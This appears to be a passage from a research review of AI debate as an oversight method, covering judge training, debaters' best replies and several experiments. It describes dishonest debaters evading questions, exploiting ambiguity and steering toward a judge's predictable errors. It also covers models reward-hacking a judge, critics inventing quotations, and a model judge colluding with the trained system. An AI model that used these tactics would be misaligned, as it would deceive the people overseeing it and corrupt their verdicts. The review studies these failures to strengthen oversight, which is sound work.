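A judge that skilled advocates can't sway may be unable to tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges. But reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts, whereas choosing at random would have changed 50%. When it first decided a case without hearing any arguments and then read one against its decision, it switched sides 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and it switched sides after reading an opposing argument in 7% or 11% of cases, depending on its reasoning setting. Suttle and Lillis conclude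 that the larger models resist persuasion partly because they rely on their own analysis, while the smallest ones seem to choose more or less at random between arguments they can't compare.

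## Whether judges can be trained to spot fallacies

A judge who recognised fallacies might resist a skilled advocate while staying open to good arguments. But nobody seems to have taught judges about fallacies and then measured their accuracy in AI debates, so all the evidence so far is indirect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews the earlier experiments on debate and describes no such trial, and searches of preprints in October 2026 found none. Those searches did not cover psychology or education journals, so they could have missed one.

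### What the training would contain

A course for judges would probably begin with definitions and examples. A straw man, for instance, is a reply to a weaker claim than the one the opponent made. Judges would then practise on short arguments and later on whole debates, and find out after each attempt whether they were right. Some of the practice arguments would have to be sound, because a judge who saw only fallacies could get every exercise right by answering "fallacy" each time.

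*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot tutor called LFTutor. The learner defends a fallacious statement from an American presidential debate, and the tutor argues back. Suppose the statement is that a candidate is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor separates the claim (he is unfit) from the grounds (the friend's scandals) and from the warrant, which is the unstated assumption that connects them. The argument fails at the warrant, which is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate.

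LFTutor chooses its reply based on what is missing from the learner's argument. It explains the flaw if the learner asks, requests evidence if the learner has given none, and asks how the evidence supports the claim if that isn't obvious. It tries to refute the argument only once it is complete. A debate judge could ask the same questions about each side's argument without knowing the name of any fallacy.

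Chatbots without special instructions were poor tutors on fallacies. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o play both tutor and student in a pilot study. The tutor never explicitly challenged the student in 53% of the conversations, and in 43% it named a fallacy without explaining it. In a later test with 1,000 simulated conversations per tutor, a basic GPT-4o tutor often gave in to the fallacy it was supposed to be teaching about. It held its position in only 8.7% of conversations, compared with 87.9% for LFTutor.

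Twenty people then tried both tutors. On average, they rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the basic tutor's at 3.35. These ratings don't show whether the learners got better at spotting fallacies. The exercise is also easier than judging a debate, because every learner worked on a statement chosen for its faulty logic. A judge has to find the fallacies among many sound arguments, and both sides may commit them.

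### The case for selecting and training judges

Researchers suggested training judges soon after they proposed debate as an oversight method. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell describe how debate could amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who is biased but willing to correct herself could become less biased after hearing two good debaters, while one who is happy to have her biases confirmed could become more biased. If a typical person falls for fallacious reasoning, debaters trained on her verdicts will learn to use it. Irving and Askell point out that developers can train judges or replace the bad ones, because they only need good judgements, whereas psychologists usually want to know how people behave in ordinary life.

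Irving and Askell compare judging debates with forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events much better than other amateurs and many professionals. These "superforecasters" kept their lead for years. Their skill came partly from particular methods and careful practice, and it grew when they worked in teams. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They suggest practice, peer review, debiasing exercises and argument mapping (drawing an argument as a diagram of claims and the reasons for them), but leave open which would work best.

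Forecasting is an easier setting for training, because forecasters eventually find out what happened. A debate judge can get feedback only on questions that somebody can already answer, so what she learns must carry over to the questions developers want debate for, which nobody can answer. Irving and Askell consider this transfer necessary for trusting debate. They note that expertise in one field often does not carry over to another, but suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might.

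People seem to differ in this ability. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, the two best judges judged 36 debates in total and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck probably explains some of this. A judge of average ability (84%) would have about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates all right, and the researchers could identify the two best judges only after seeing everyone's results. A developer who selected judges on one set of debates would need to test them on another.

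The same trial also came closest to giving debate judges a long course of practice. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said the project was in effect training the judges because they learned whether their verdicts were right. They came in for several hours a week over several months and often discussed how to judge carefully. Even so, they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. The trial had no group of judges without feedback, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

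Bowman also raised the possibility that people might keep misjudging some kinds of argument no matter how often they are warned about a particular fallacy. He thought this could undermine the whole approach, and that nobody had good evidence about how likely it was, because the question falls between established scientific fields.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, builds on Irving and Askell's questions but focuses mainly on finding procedures that cope with human error. It proposes experiments on giving more weight to confident judgements, pooling judgements, letting judges confer, giving them more time and lending them weaker AI assistants. It does not propose teaching people about fallacies, but one proposal comes close. Laypeople can sometimes tell whether an expert is trustworthy from the tone or crispness of a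 message, and the institute asks whether similar signs exist for AI systems. The institute is also looking for debate rules that still work when judges are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which, as UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, has invited researchers to apply for funding to work on the *Cognitive Science* agenda.

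### Guidance and professional experience

Even good advice on what to check may not make people better at checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. Everyone saw a long answer by GPT-4 to each question and could research it online. They knew that these answers were usually but not always right. About half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

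This guidance gave no overall advantage. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions out of 48, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Nobody in this experiment argued for the other answer, and the participants received a list of questions instead of a course on reasoning. A judge trained to recognise fallacies may do better, but she would still be tempted to look for them mainly in the argument she already disbelieves.

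In a smaller experiment, the same researchers had 192 people each answer four questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer. Those who read the debates were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model was right 75% of the time on its own, so neither group did better than it could have by accepting the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that this kind of deference partly explains the result of a 2022 experiment by other researchers, in which people working with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone on a test of general knowledge. They reanalysed the conversations and found that people were right more often when they asked the chatbot less, and most often when they asked it nothing. People may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That is a sensible way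 to score well, but it won't catch the errors of a system more knowledgeable than its judge. A trial of fallacy training would also have to rule out this strategy, for instance by reporting how judges do on the questions where the AI is wrong.

Professional judges have far more practice at weighing arguments than any short course could provide, yet they still make predictable mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence about it. For example, if one driver in 1,000 is drunk and a breath test is falsely positive for 1% of sober drivers, most drivers who test positive are sober. People who neglect the base rate will think that nearly all of them are drunk.

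According to Liu and colleagues, *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) found that court judges were prone to fast, intuitive thinking, and proposed remedies such as checklists and a requirement to consider several factors in turn. Liu and colleagues add that such measures have made different judges' decisions more alike. They suggest asking debate judges to assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to objections before giving a verdict.

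A checklist can make judges' verdicts more uniform without making them more accurate. If five of ten judges wrongly convict and it persuades the other five to do the same, the verdicts become unanimous but less accurate. A checklist would still have a practical advantage over a course, because judges can consult it during the debate instead of relying on memory.

### Suspicion and discernment

A similar worry applies to inoculation against misinformation, a kind of training that shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they will recognise the techniques later. People tend to trust misleading messages less after this training, but researchers disagree about whether they have become better at telling true messages from false ones or only more suspicious of both.

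Training for debate judges could go wrong in the same way, and its effect would depend on the format. In one format, an AI gives an answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Suppose training raises the share of false answers she rejects from 60% to 80%, and the share of true answers she rejects from 30% to 50%. A trainer who tested her only on false answers would conclude that the training had worked. But if half of the answers are false, her accuracy is 65% both before training, (60 + 70) / 2, and after it, (80 + 50) / 2, because the extra true answers she rejects cancel out the extra false ones.

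With other mixtures of true and false answers, the same change helps or does harm. If f is the share of answers that are false, r_F the rate at which she rejects false answers and r_T the rate at which she rejects true ones, then

accuracy = f × r_F + (1 − f) × (1 − r_T).

| Share of answers that are false (illustrative) | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 56% |
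| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% |

The training therefore makes the judge less accurate when the AI's answers are mostly true and more accurate when they are mostly false. A trial in which most answers were false could make useless training look effective.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two effects. *Can we trust the judge* proposes applying it to judges in debates. Its usual measure of discernment is

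z(r_F) − z(r_T),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. In the example, discernment rises only from 0.78 to 0.84. If training had made the judge more suspicious and changed nothing else, so that she rejected 50% of true answers, she would have rejected 78% of the false ones. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in catching errors is suspicion.

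A more suspicious judge can still be useful. In the illustrative case with equal numbers of true and false answers, 64% of the answers the judge accepted before training were true, compared with 71% afterward. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding mistakes might welcome that, but could get almost the same result more easily by telling the judge to accept an answer only when she is quite sure.

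### Teaching model judges

Work on model judges shows both that training can help and that suspicion can be a problem. Bowman described early work at Anthropic in which researchers alternated between training a version of Claude 2 to judge debates, by giving it the right answers, and training other versions to persuade it. Each debater wrote one long argument. The judge became more accurate, although Bowman said its scores were still not great. So a model judge can apparently improve through feedback alone, without being taught about fallacies.

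Training the judge may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, however. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when the debaters had more training, although nobody trained the judge on their debates. Better debaters may give a judge more useful information. To isolate the effect of training the judge, researchers would have to show the same debates to trained and untrained versions of the judge.

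Feedback works best where the judge's task is narrow. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a game in which a weak model classifies an image after seeing only four of its 36 cells. After training on the games it faced, the model judged them close to optimally. Open-ended argument doesn't give a judge such a small set of situations to learn.

Telling a model judge what to look for is easier than retraining it, but the model may take the instruction too far. In an example from outside debate, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models inspect solutions to hard science problems for shortcuts, meaning methods that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini model flagged 26.4% and a Claude model 25.8%, and they largely flagged the same ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. It tended to respond to stricter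 rules by flagging more, so the study used a majority vote of the three models.

Elasky and colleagues saw the same problem in their programming debates, where a judge told to distrust the proposer sometimes invented a counterexample to reject a correct program. An instruction to watch for fallacies could likewise lead a model to report fallacies in sound arguments. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge debates with no fallacies and counting how many it reports.

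### When the judge hears both sides

In a two-sided debate, the judge has to choose one of the answers, so she can't act on a general suspicion by rejecting both. Her choice therefore depends on whether she detects more fallacies on the dishonest side than on the honest one.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Let d be the probability that the judge flags a fallacy in the dishonest debater's case and h the probability that she flags one in the honest debater's case, whether or not it is really there. Assume that the two flags are independent. If she flags only one side, she rules against it. If she flags both or neither, she decides as she otherwise would, and is right with probability a. Her accuracy is then

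d(1 − h) + a[dh + (1 − d)(1 − h)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and that training raises d from 0.3 to 0.6 and h from 0.1 to 0.2.

| What the judge flags | Before training | After training | Chance that her verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dishonest side | 27% | 48% | 100% |
| Only the honest side | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Both sides or neither | 66% | 44% | 60% |

Her accuracy rises from 27 + 0.6 × 66 = 66.6% to 48 + 0.6 × 44 = 74.4%. She wrongly flags the honest side twice as often as before, but she flags it alone in only one more debate per 100.

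If training had instead raised both probabilities by 20 points, as in the accept-or-reject example, d would be 0.5 and h would be 0.3. Her accuracy would fall from 66.6% to 65%. If she flagged each side half the time regardless of honesty, she would be right in 55% of debates, which is worse than if she had ignored her flags.

How good the flags have to be depends on how good the judge already is. Rearranging the formula shows that following them raises her accuracy above a only if

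d(1 − h) / h(1 − d) > a / (1 − a).

The left-hand side is the number of debates in which she flags only the dishonest side, divided by the number in which she flags only the honest side. After training, this is 48 / 8 = 6. A judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time needs a ratio above only 1.5, so the flags help her a great deal. But the judges in the trial by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time, and at that level the ratio has to be above 7.3. If they had received the same illustrative training and ruled against the flagged side whenever they flagged only one, their accuracy would have fallen slightly, to 86.7%. A good judge should therefore weigh a fallacy alongside other considerations, while a judge who is nearly guessing can rule on the fallacy alone.

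Existing experiments do not provide realistic values for d and h. Liu and colleagues' judges were less likely to choose a side they had identified as manipulated, but that side was honest half of the time. The model also assumes that a fallacy is equally informative to the judge in easy and hard debates, and that training the judge does not change how debaters argue.

Even an effect as large as the one in the example would be hard to detect. If each judge read a single debate, a trial would need about 530 trained and 530 untrained judges to have an 80% chance of finding a real increase from 66.6% to 74.4%. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges in total. Having each person judge several debates would reduce the number of people needed, but researchers would then have to ensure that practice during the test did not obscure the difference between the groups. The untrained group should also spend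 equal time on some other lesson, since an hour of any training may make people read more carefully.

### What a fallacy cannot tell the judge

A debater can argue badly for a true conclusion. Suppose two debaters disagree over whether a town's flood barrier would stop a five-metre surge. The honest debater says it would, because the town has not flooded since the barrier opened. That reasoning is weak, since there may have been no large surge in that time. The dishonest debater says the barrier is four metres high, so a five-metre surge would go over the top. That reasoning is valid, but the barrier is six metres high. A judge who had learned to spot fallacies and used only that skill would flag the honest debater's argument and choose the wrong answer.

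Judges in Khan and colleagues' trial often reached wrong verdicts because the honest debater argued badly. When that debater failed to quote the decisive passage, recognising a fallacy would not have helped the judges. Another common cause was that judges misread the debate or overlooked the key evidence. A course in careful reading might reduce those errors even if it didn't cover fallacies.

Sometimes the judge has misunderstood the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts about theoretical computer science, in which a layperson sided with the liar for this reason. The honest debater didn't realise what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout a second debate on a different question, and everyone who judged it chose the honest side.

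The dishonest debater's claim about the height of the barrier is a false premise, so the judge has no faulty step in the reasoning to find. Training can still help her by teaching her to ask, as LFTutor does, what evidence supports the premise that the rest of the argument depends on. Whether she gets a reliable answer depends on what the debaters know and what the rules allow them to show her.

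## How a debater would best respond to a trained judge

If a judge takes a course on fallacies and a developer then rewards debaters for winning her verdicts, training will shift the debaters towards whatever arguments still win. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a language model was trained on its own verdicts without an answer key. The share of its answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

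If we treat the judge as a fixed rule that turns a transcript into a verdict, the debater's best reply is the strategy that wins most often with that judge against a given opponent. Developers create this situation when they train debaters against a frozen judge, a model that they don't update during that training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for analysing debates. The plan by Buhl and colleagues also depends on best replies, since it needs debate rules under which both debaters are honest when each plays its best reply to the other.

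### When the dishonest side stops using fallacies

In the flagging example, training raised the judge's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.4%. The trained judge flagged the dishonest side in 60% of debates and the honest side in 20%. When she flagged only one side, she ruled against it. In the other debates, she was right 60% of the time.

Suppose the dishonest debater now stops committing fallacies that she can detect. She still raises some false alarms, so she flags its case 20% of the time, as often as she flags the honest one. She flags only the dishonest side in 16% of debates, only the honest side in another 16%, and both or neither in 68%. Her accuracy is

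16 + 0.6 × 68 = 56.8%.

That is lower than before the course and than the 60% she would get by ignoring her flags, which no longer carry any information about who is honest.

The course causes only part of the drop. In this version of the example, fallacies never made the dishonest debater more persuasive, so it would also have done better without them against the untrained judge. If she had flagged both sides 10% of the time in that case, her accuracy would have been 58.2%. The course increases the dishonest debater's incentive to give up fallacies. Doing so gains it 8.4 percentage points against the untrained judge and 17.6 points against the trained one.

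A debater presumably uses fallacies because they work on people who don't notice them. If its other arguments are less persuasive, giving up fallacies will make the judge right more often in the debates her flags don't settle. If a is her accuracy in those debates without the fallacies, her overall accuracy is 0.16 + 0.68a, which exceeds the original 66.6% only if a is above about 0.744.

| a, once the fallacies are gone | Accuracy if the dishonest debater gives up fallacies | Its best reply to the trained judge | Resulting accuracy |
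|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% | Give them up | 56.8% |
| 70% | 63.6% | Give them up | 63.6% |
| 80% | 70.4% | Give them up | 70.4% |
| 90% | 77.2% | Keep using them | 74.4% |

Training the judge therefore helps when the tactics that replace fallacies are clearly weaker than the fallacies were before training. The judge keeps the full benefit only if the replacement tactics are so weak (a above about 0.86) that the dishonest debater prefers to keep using fallacies and being caught.

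There is little evidence on whether jargon, anchoring and verbosity are weaker tactics than fallacies. The margins of error in the experiment by Liu and colleagues are too wide to rank the four, but their figures don't suggest that a debater would lose much by replacing fallacies with one of the others.

Flags can be useful even when the judge finds no fallacies, because they can deter the dishonest debater from using them. In the 80% row, a judge who follows her flags is right 70.4% of the time. She might notice that the debates contain hardly any fallacies, start ignoring her flags and be right 80% of the time. But the dishonest debater could then use fallacies without penalty, and once it went back to using them, her accuracy would fall to 60%. A developer who cancelled the course after finding no fallacies in the debates could be making the same mistake.

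### What can replace a fallacy

A dishonest debater that defends a false answer with a valid deductive argument must use at least one false premise, because a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. The debater that gave the wrong height for the flood barrier was in this position. If the argument weighs evidence instead, every premise can be true and the inference reasonable, but the debater has to leave out any evidence that would reverse the conclusion.

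Whether the judge is better off facing these tactics than fallacies depends on what the honest debater can show her. The honest debater can easily refute a false height if both sides can quote the engineer's drawings and the judge knows the quotations are genuine. If he has read the same documents as his opponent, he can also supply evidence the opponent left out. Without a shared source that she trusts, the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. She might have had a better chance with a fallacy, which she could have found in the transcript. This suggests that fallacy training will do more good in debates with verified evidence.

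Switching to obfuscated arguments would be worse for the judge, because her training doesn't help with a flaw that nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to make such arguments a losing strategy.

A judge who sees only part of the argument also can't detect some fallacies. Buhl and colleagues worry about a debater that defines the same term differently in different subclaims. Suppose one subclaim is that a program is safe, where "safe" means it passed its tests, and another is that safe programs need no supervision, where "safe" means they cannot do harm. Each may be acceptable on its own, but it doesn't follow that this program needs no supervision. A judge who reads both subclaims would have a good chance of spotting the shift. But in the protocols that save the most human time, she reads only the last small claim in a chain, so she can't spot it however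 well she knows the fallacy. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination deals with this problem but prover-estimator debate does not.

### The honest debater's reply

Training the judge changes the honest debater's best response too. Because the judge now penalises bad reasoning, the honest debater gains by arguing more carefully. It also gains by pointing out its opponent's fallacies, which she can recognise once someone shows her where they are.

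Care is worth more than accusation in the flagging example. With a at 0.6, her accuracy is

0.6 + 0.4d − 0.6h + 0.2dh,

where d and h are again the chances that she flags the dishonest and the honest side. If she flags only the honest side, she is certain to get wrong a debate that she would otherwise have had a 60% chance of getting right. If she flags only the dishonest side, she gains just the remaining 40%. Starting from 56.8%, where both d and h are 0.2, cutting h to 0.05 raises her accuracy to 65.2%. Even a perfect record for the honest side, with h at 0, would bring her only to 68%.

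The honest debater also has to expose some of the flaws in the new tactics to regain most of the training's initial benefit. If it doubles d to 0.4 while h stays at 0.05, the judge is right 73.4% of the time. This is possible because an honest debater can repair its case more easily than a dishonest one. A true conclusion usually has sound arguments in its favour, so the honest debater can drop a bad argument and look for a better one. The dishonest debater can only replace its fallacies with something else misleading.

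But a dishonest debater can make accusations too. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that a zero-sum reward gives it reason to attack every honest argument as well as it can, even when it is unlikely to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models trained on a judge model's feedback instead of a person's, the critic routinely invented quotations from its opponent or falsely claimed that the opponent had misread the problem. If false accusations raise h back to 0.2 while d stays at 0.4, the judge's accuracy is 65.6%, slightly worse than before she took the course.

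A course on fallacies could make judges more likely to believe false accusations of fallacy. A judge who has learned that appeals to authority are a fallacy may mark down a debater for citing a toxicologist on the effects of a poison, even though the toxicologist's opinion is good evidence. A dishonest opponent could exploit this new error. Having judges practice on sound arguments that resemble fallacies might prevent it.

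The honest reply outweighs the dishonest adaptation only if true accusations persuade the judge much more often than false ones. For that, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw, and the judge must be able to check the accusation herself. Like the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested, the honest debater must also notice fallacies the judge would miss, since pointing out one she would have noticed anyway adds nothing.

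A debater whose argument is attacked also needs a chance to reply, because an attack on a sound argument may convince the judge until the other side answers it. In the RLAIF experiments, a model that could answer its critic but trained with a deliberately weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one that trained with the normal judge but could not answer its critic.

### Errors that an opponent can steer towards

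The damage from a judge's errors depends on whether a debater can predict them. In the charity example, two debaters narrow a dispute over 1,024 donations to a single receipt. Suppose the claimant's total is correct, the opponent is dishonest, and the judge reads 99% of receipts correctly.

If the judge's mistakes are random slips, such as a moment's inattention, she has a 1% chance of misreading whichever receipt she gets. The opponent can choose any path through the list and will still win only about one debate in 100.

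But perhaps she makes mistakes because one volunteer writes sevens that look like ones, and she misreads them every time. About ten of the 1,024 receipts are his. An opponent that knows this can pick one of them and choose the half containing it in every round until it is the only receipt left. She misreads it, concludes that the claimant's figure is wrong, and rejects a correct total. She still reads about 99% of the receipts correctly, but she reaches the wrong verdict in every debate of this kind. A dishonest claimant could also exploit her mistakes by placing its false figure on a receipt that she will misread in its favour.

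A debater may have fewer endings to choose from than this. If it can steer the debate to any of n questions, and the judge has a fixed, independent chance ε of being wrong about each, the probability that at least one of them will give it the wrong verdict it needs is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Questions the debater can choose from | Judge wrong on 2% of questions | Judge wrong on 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|
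| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 69 questions to choose from, the dishonest debater has an even chance against a judge who is right 99% of the time. The table also shows that if a course halves her errors, a debater with few questions to choose from loses about half of its opportunities, but a debater with 1,000 loses almost none, because it needs only one error and plenty remain. This is the worst case, since the calculation assumes that the debater knows where the judge goes wrong and that its opponent can't steer the debate elsewhere. The debater could learn where she goes wrong, for example, by training against her for long enough.

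More generally, UK AISI distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters put to them. A judge may be wrong about only a small share of ordinary questions, but most of the debaters' questions may fall within that share. Developers can at least find the debaters' questions by watching where debates between trained debaters end. A milder form of this selection occurs in courts. *The Judging Game*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, argues that because clear cases tend to settle, even a competent and mostly impartial judge may seem to decide the remaining ones by tossing a coin.

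Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their paper *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win when a debate splits claims into smaller ones. They argue that we therefore shouldn't rely on a judge's average accuracy, because she has to be accurate even on the claims she judges worst among those an adversary can reach. They call for solutions and suggest diverse juries as one.

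By that standard, the human trials so far provide little evidence about safety under training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its debaters defended fixed, assigned statements, so its results describe the average case. The trial by Khan and colleagues has a similar limitation, because none of its debaters trained on the verdicts of its human judges.

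### What a safety case would require of the judge

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show about human judgement before relying on debate to argue that a system is safe. They ask for a limit only on systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that exploit people's biases or emotions, because random errors should average out in training. Because a model replaces the human judge in most training debates, the developer needs two such limits, one on how far people's verdicts depart from the truth and one on how far the model's verdicts depart from people's.

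Buhl and colleagues propose checking human verdicts through trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers. For those questions, researchers can check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. Testing how well judges resist fallacies would be one such check, but it would miss any bias that nobody has thought to test for. It would also need debaters that had already adapted to the judges, since otherwise it would measure errors on the wrong questions.

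The main danger with the model judge is that it might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge is capable of this deception. They admit that the test may not work for a sufficiently capable judge. The developer would then have to rely on the plan's other safeguards against scheming.

They leave open how low the systematic error has to be, but their argument about harm offers one way to approach the question. They assume that every mistake the agent makes is as damaging as it could be, and compare the expected number of mistakes with the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run and goes wrong in 1% of them makes 20 mistakes on average, so the plan would be acceptable only if sabotage took far more than 20 bad actions. A judge's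 systematic errors matter here because they make the trained agent go wrong more often.

The judge's error rate is hard to measure. In the comments on UK AISI's post, a reader asks how anyone could verify it on questions that have no answer key. One suggestion is to have larger, more expert teams answer some of the same questions with extra time. Another is to design the debate to withstand as many errors as possible without becoming useless, though the number of errors tolerated would then depend on what is practical for developers rather than on what is safe.

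Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the plan. They limit the plan to AI research partly because moral and emotional biases probably matter less there, though they still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. The plan also needs debaters that don't hold back winning strategies, but a debater that explores thoroughly is more likely to find any large systematic error in the judge.

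## What debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning

Training may never teach a debater the theoretically best strategy against a judge. To learn which tactics debaters do discover, researchers have to reward them for winning and watch what they do. The first debaters in such experiments were people, and the dishonest ones soon found tactics that worked.

### Evasive people and stricter rules

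Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding physics but little calculation. In one, the reader must work out whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other tried to win with a worse one.

At first, the debaters could write more or less freely. When the honest debater questioned a weak point, the dishonest one would ignore the question, pretend not to understand it or ask a different one in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In other debates, the dishonest debater chose a misleading way to break the problem down and then made only true claims within it. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably reach the right verdict. Barnes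 and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but they don't report having met this target.

They responded with stricter rules. Both debaters had to present a case and then object to parts of the other's case, and they wrote at the same time so that neither could set the terms of the debate. The next round covered a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

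That made evasion harder, but debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, too few to define their terms, and the dishonest ones exploited the ambiguity. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If challenged on the displacement, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does displace more water once it sinks. If challenged on the overflow, the debater could say that the term meant the ice and the air together, though neither meaning made both claims true.

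The next rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The honest debater can ask the copy that has just made the claim about the iceberg whether it means the ice alone. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

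Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues approximated the cross-examination rule. A debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the round in question, have the opponent commit to a meaning, and continue from there. The researchers found cross-examination promising in several debates. In the complexity-theory model, it extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. It didn't solve the next problem they met, obfuscated arguments.

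### Early training on a judge's confidence

Barnes and colleagues' debaters knew that they were supposed to look for weaknesses in the rules. A training algorithm doesn't look for them deliberately, but it can try far more arguments than a person can. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that an early attempt to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had more success a year later with a small model, Llama-3-8B. The model wrote two speeches for the same side of a debate, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side after each one. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech to the second with probability

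σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two levels of confidence, γ sets how strongly a difference counts, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If γ were 10 and the speeches led to confidence of 0.7 and 0.5, the target would be σ(2), or 88%. The right answer doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation.

Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. The debaters argued for assigned answers about a story the judge couldn't read, so the experiment measured whether training made debates more informative, not whether it would lead a model to give more correct answers of its own.

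### A model that learns from a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) comes closer to the 2018 design because the debating model chooses its own answers and the judge can read the whole question. The debating model is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not updated during training.

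In each debate, the model first writes a solution as the generator and then attacks it as the critic. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the same model. In one, the judge read the solution without criticism. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives an approximate ceiling on performance.

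| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the performance gap. That figure is imprecise because the gap is under five points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' interval, debate would have recovered about 65%. The gain is only two points, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

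After the peak, the model trained without a critic became less accurate even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. This stability matters more than the two-point difference because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Measuring what happens to the judge

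Falling accuracy with rising reward suggests that the model has learned to exploit the judge. To measure this directly, the researchers treated the judge as a test for correct answers and tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

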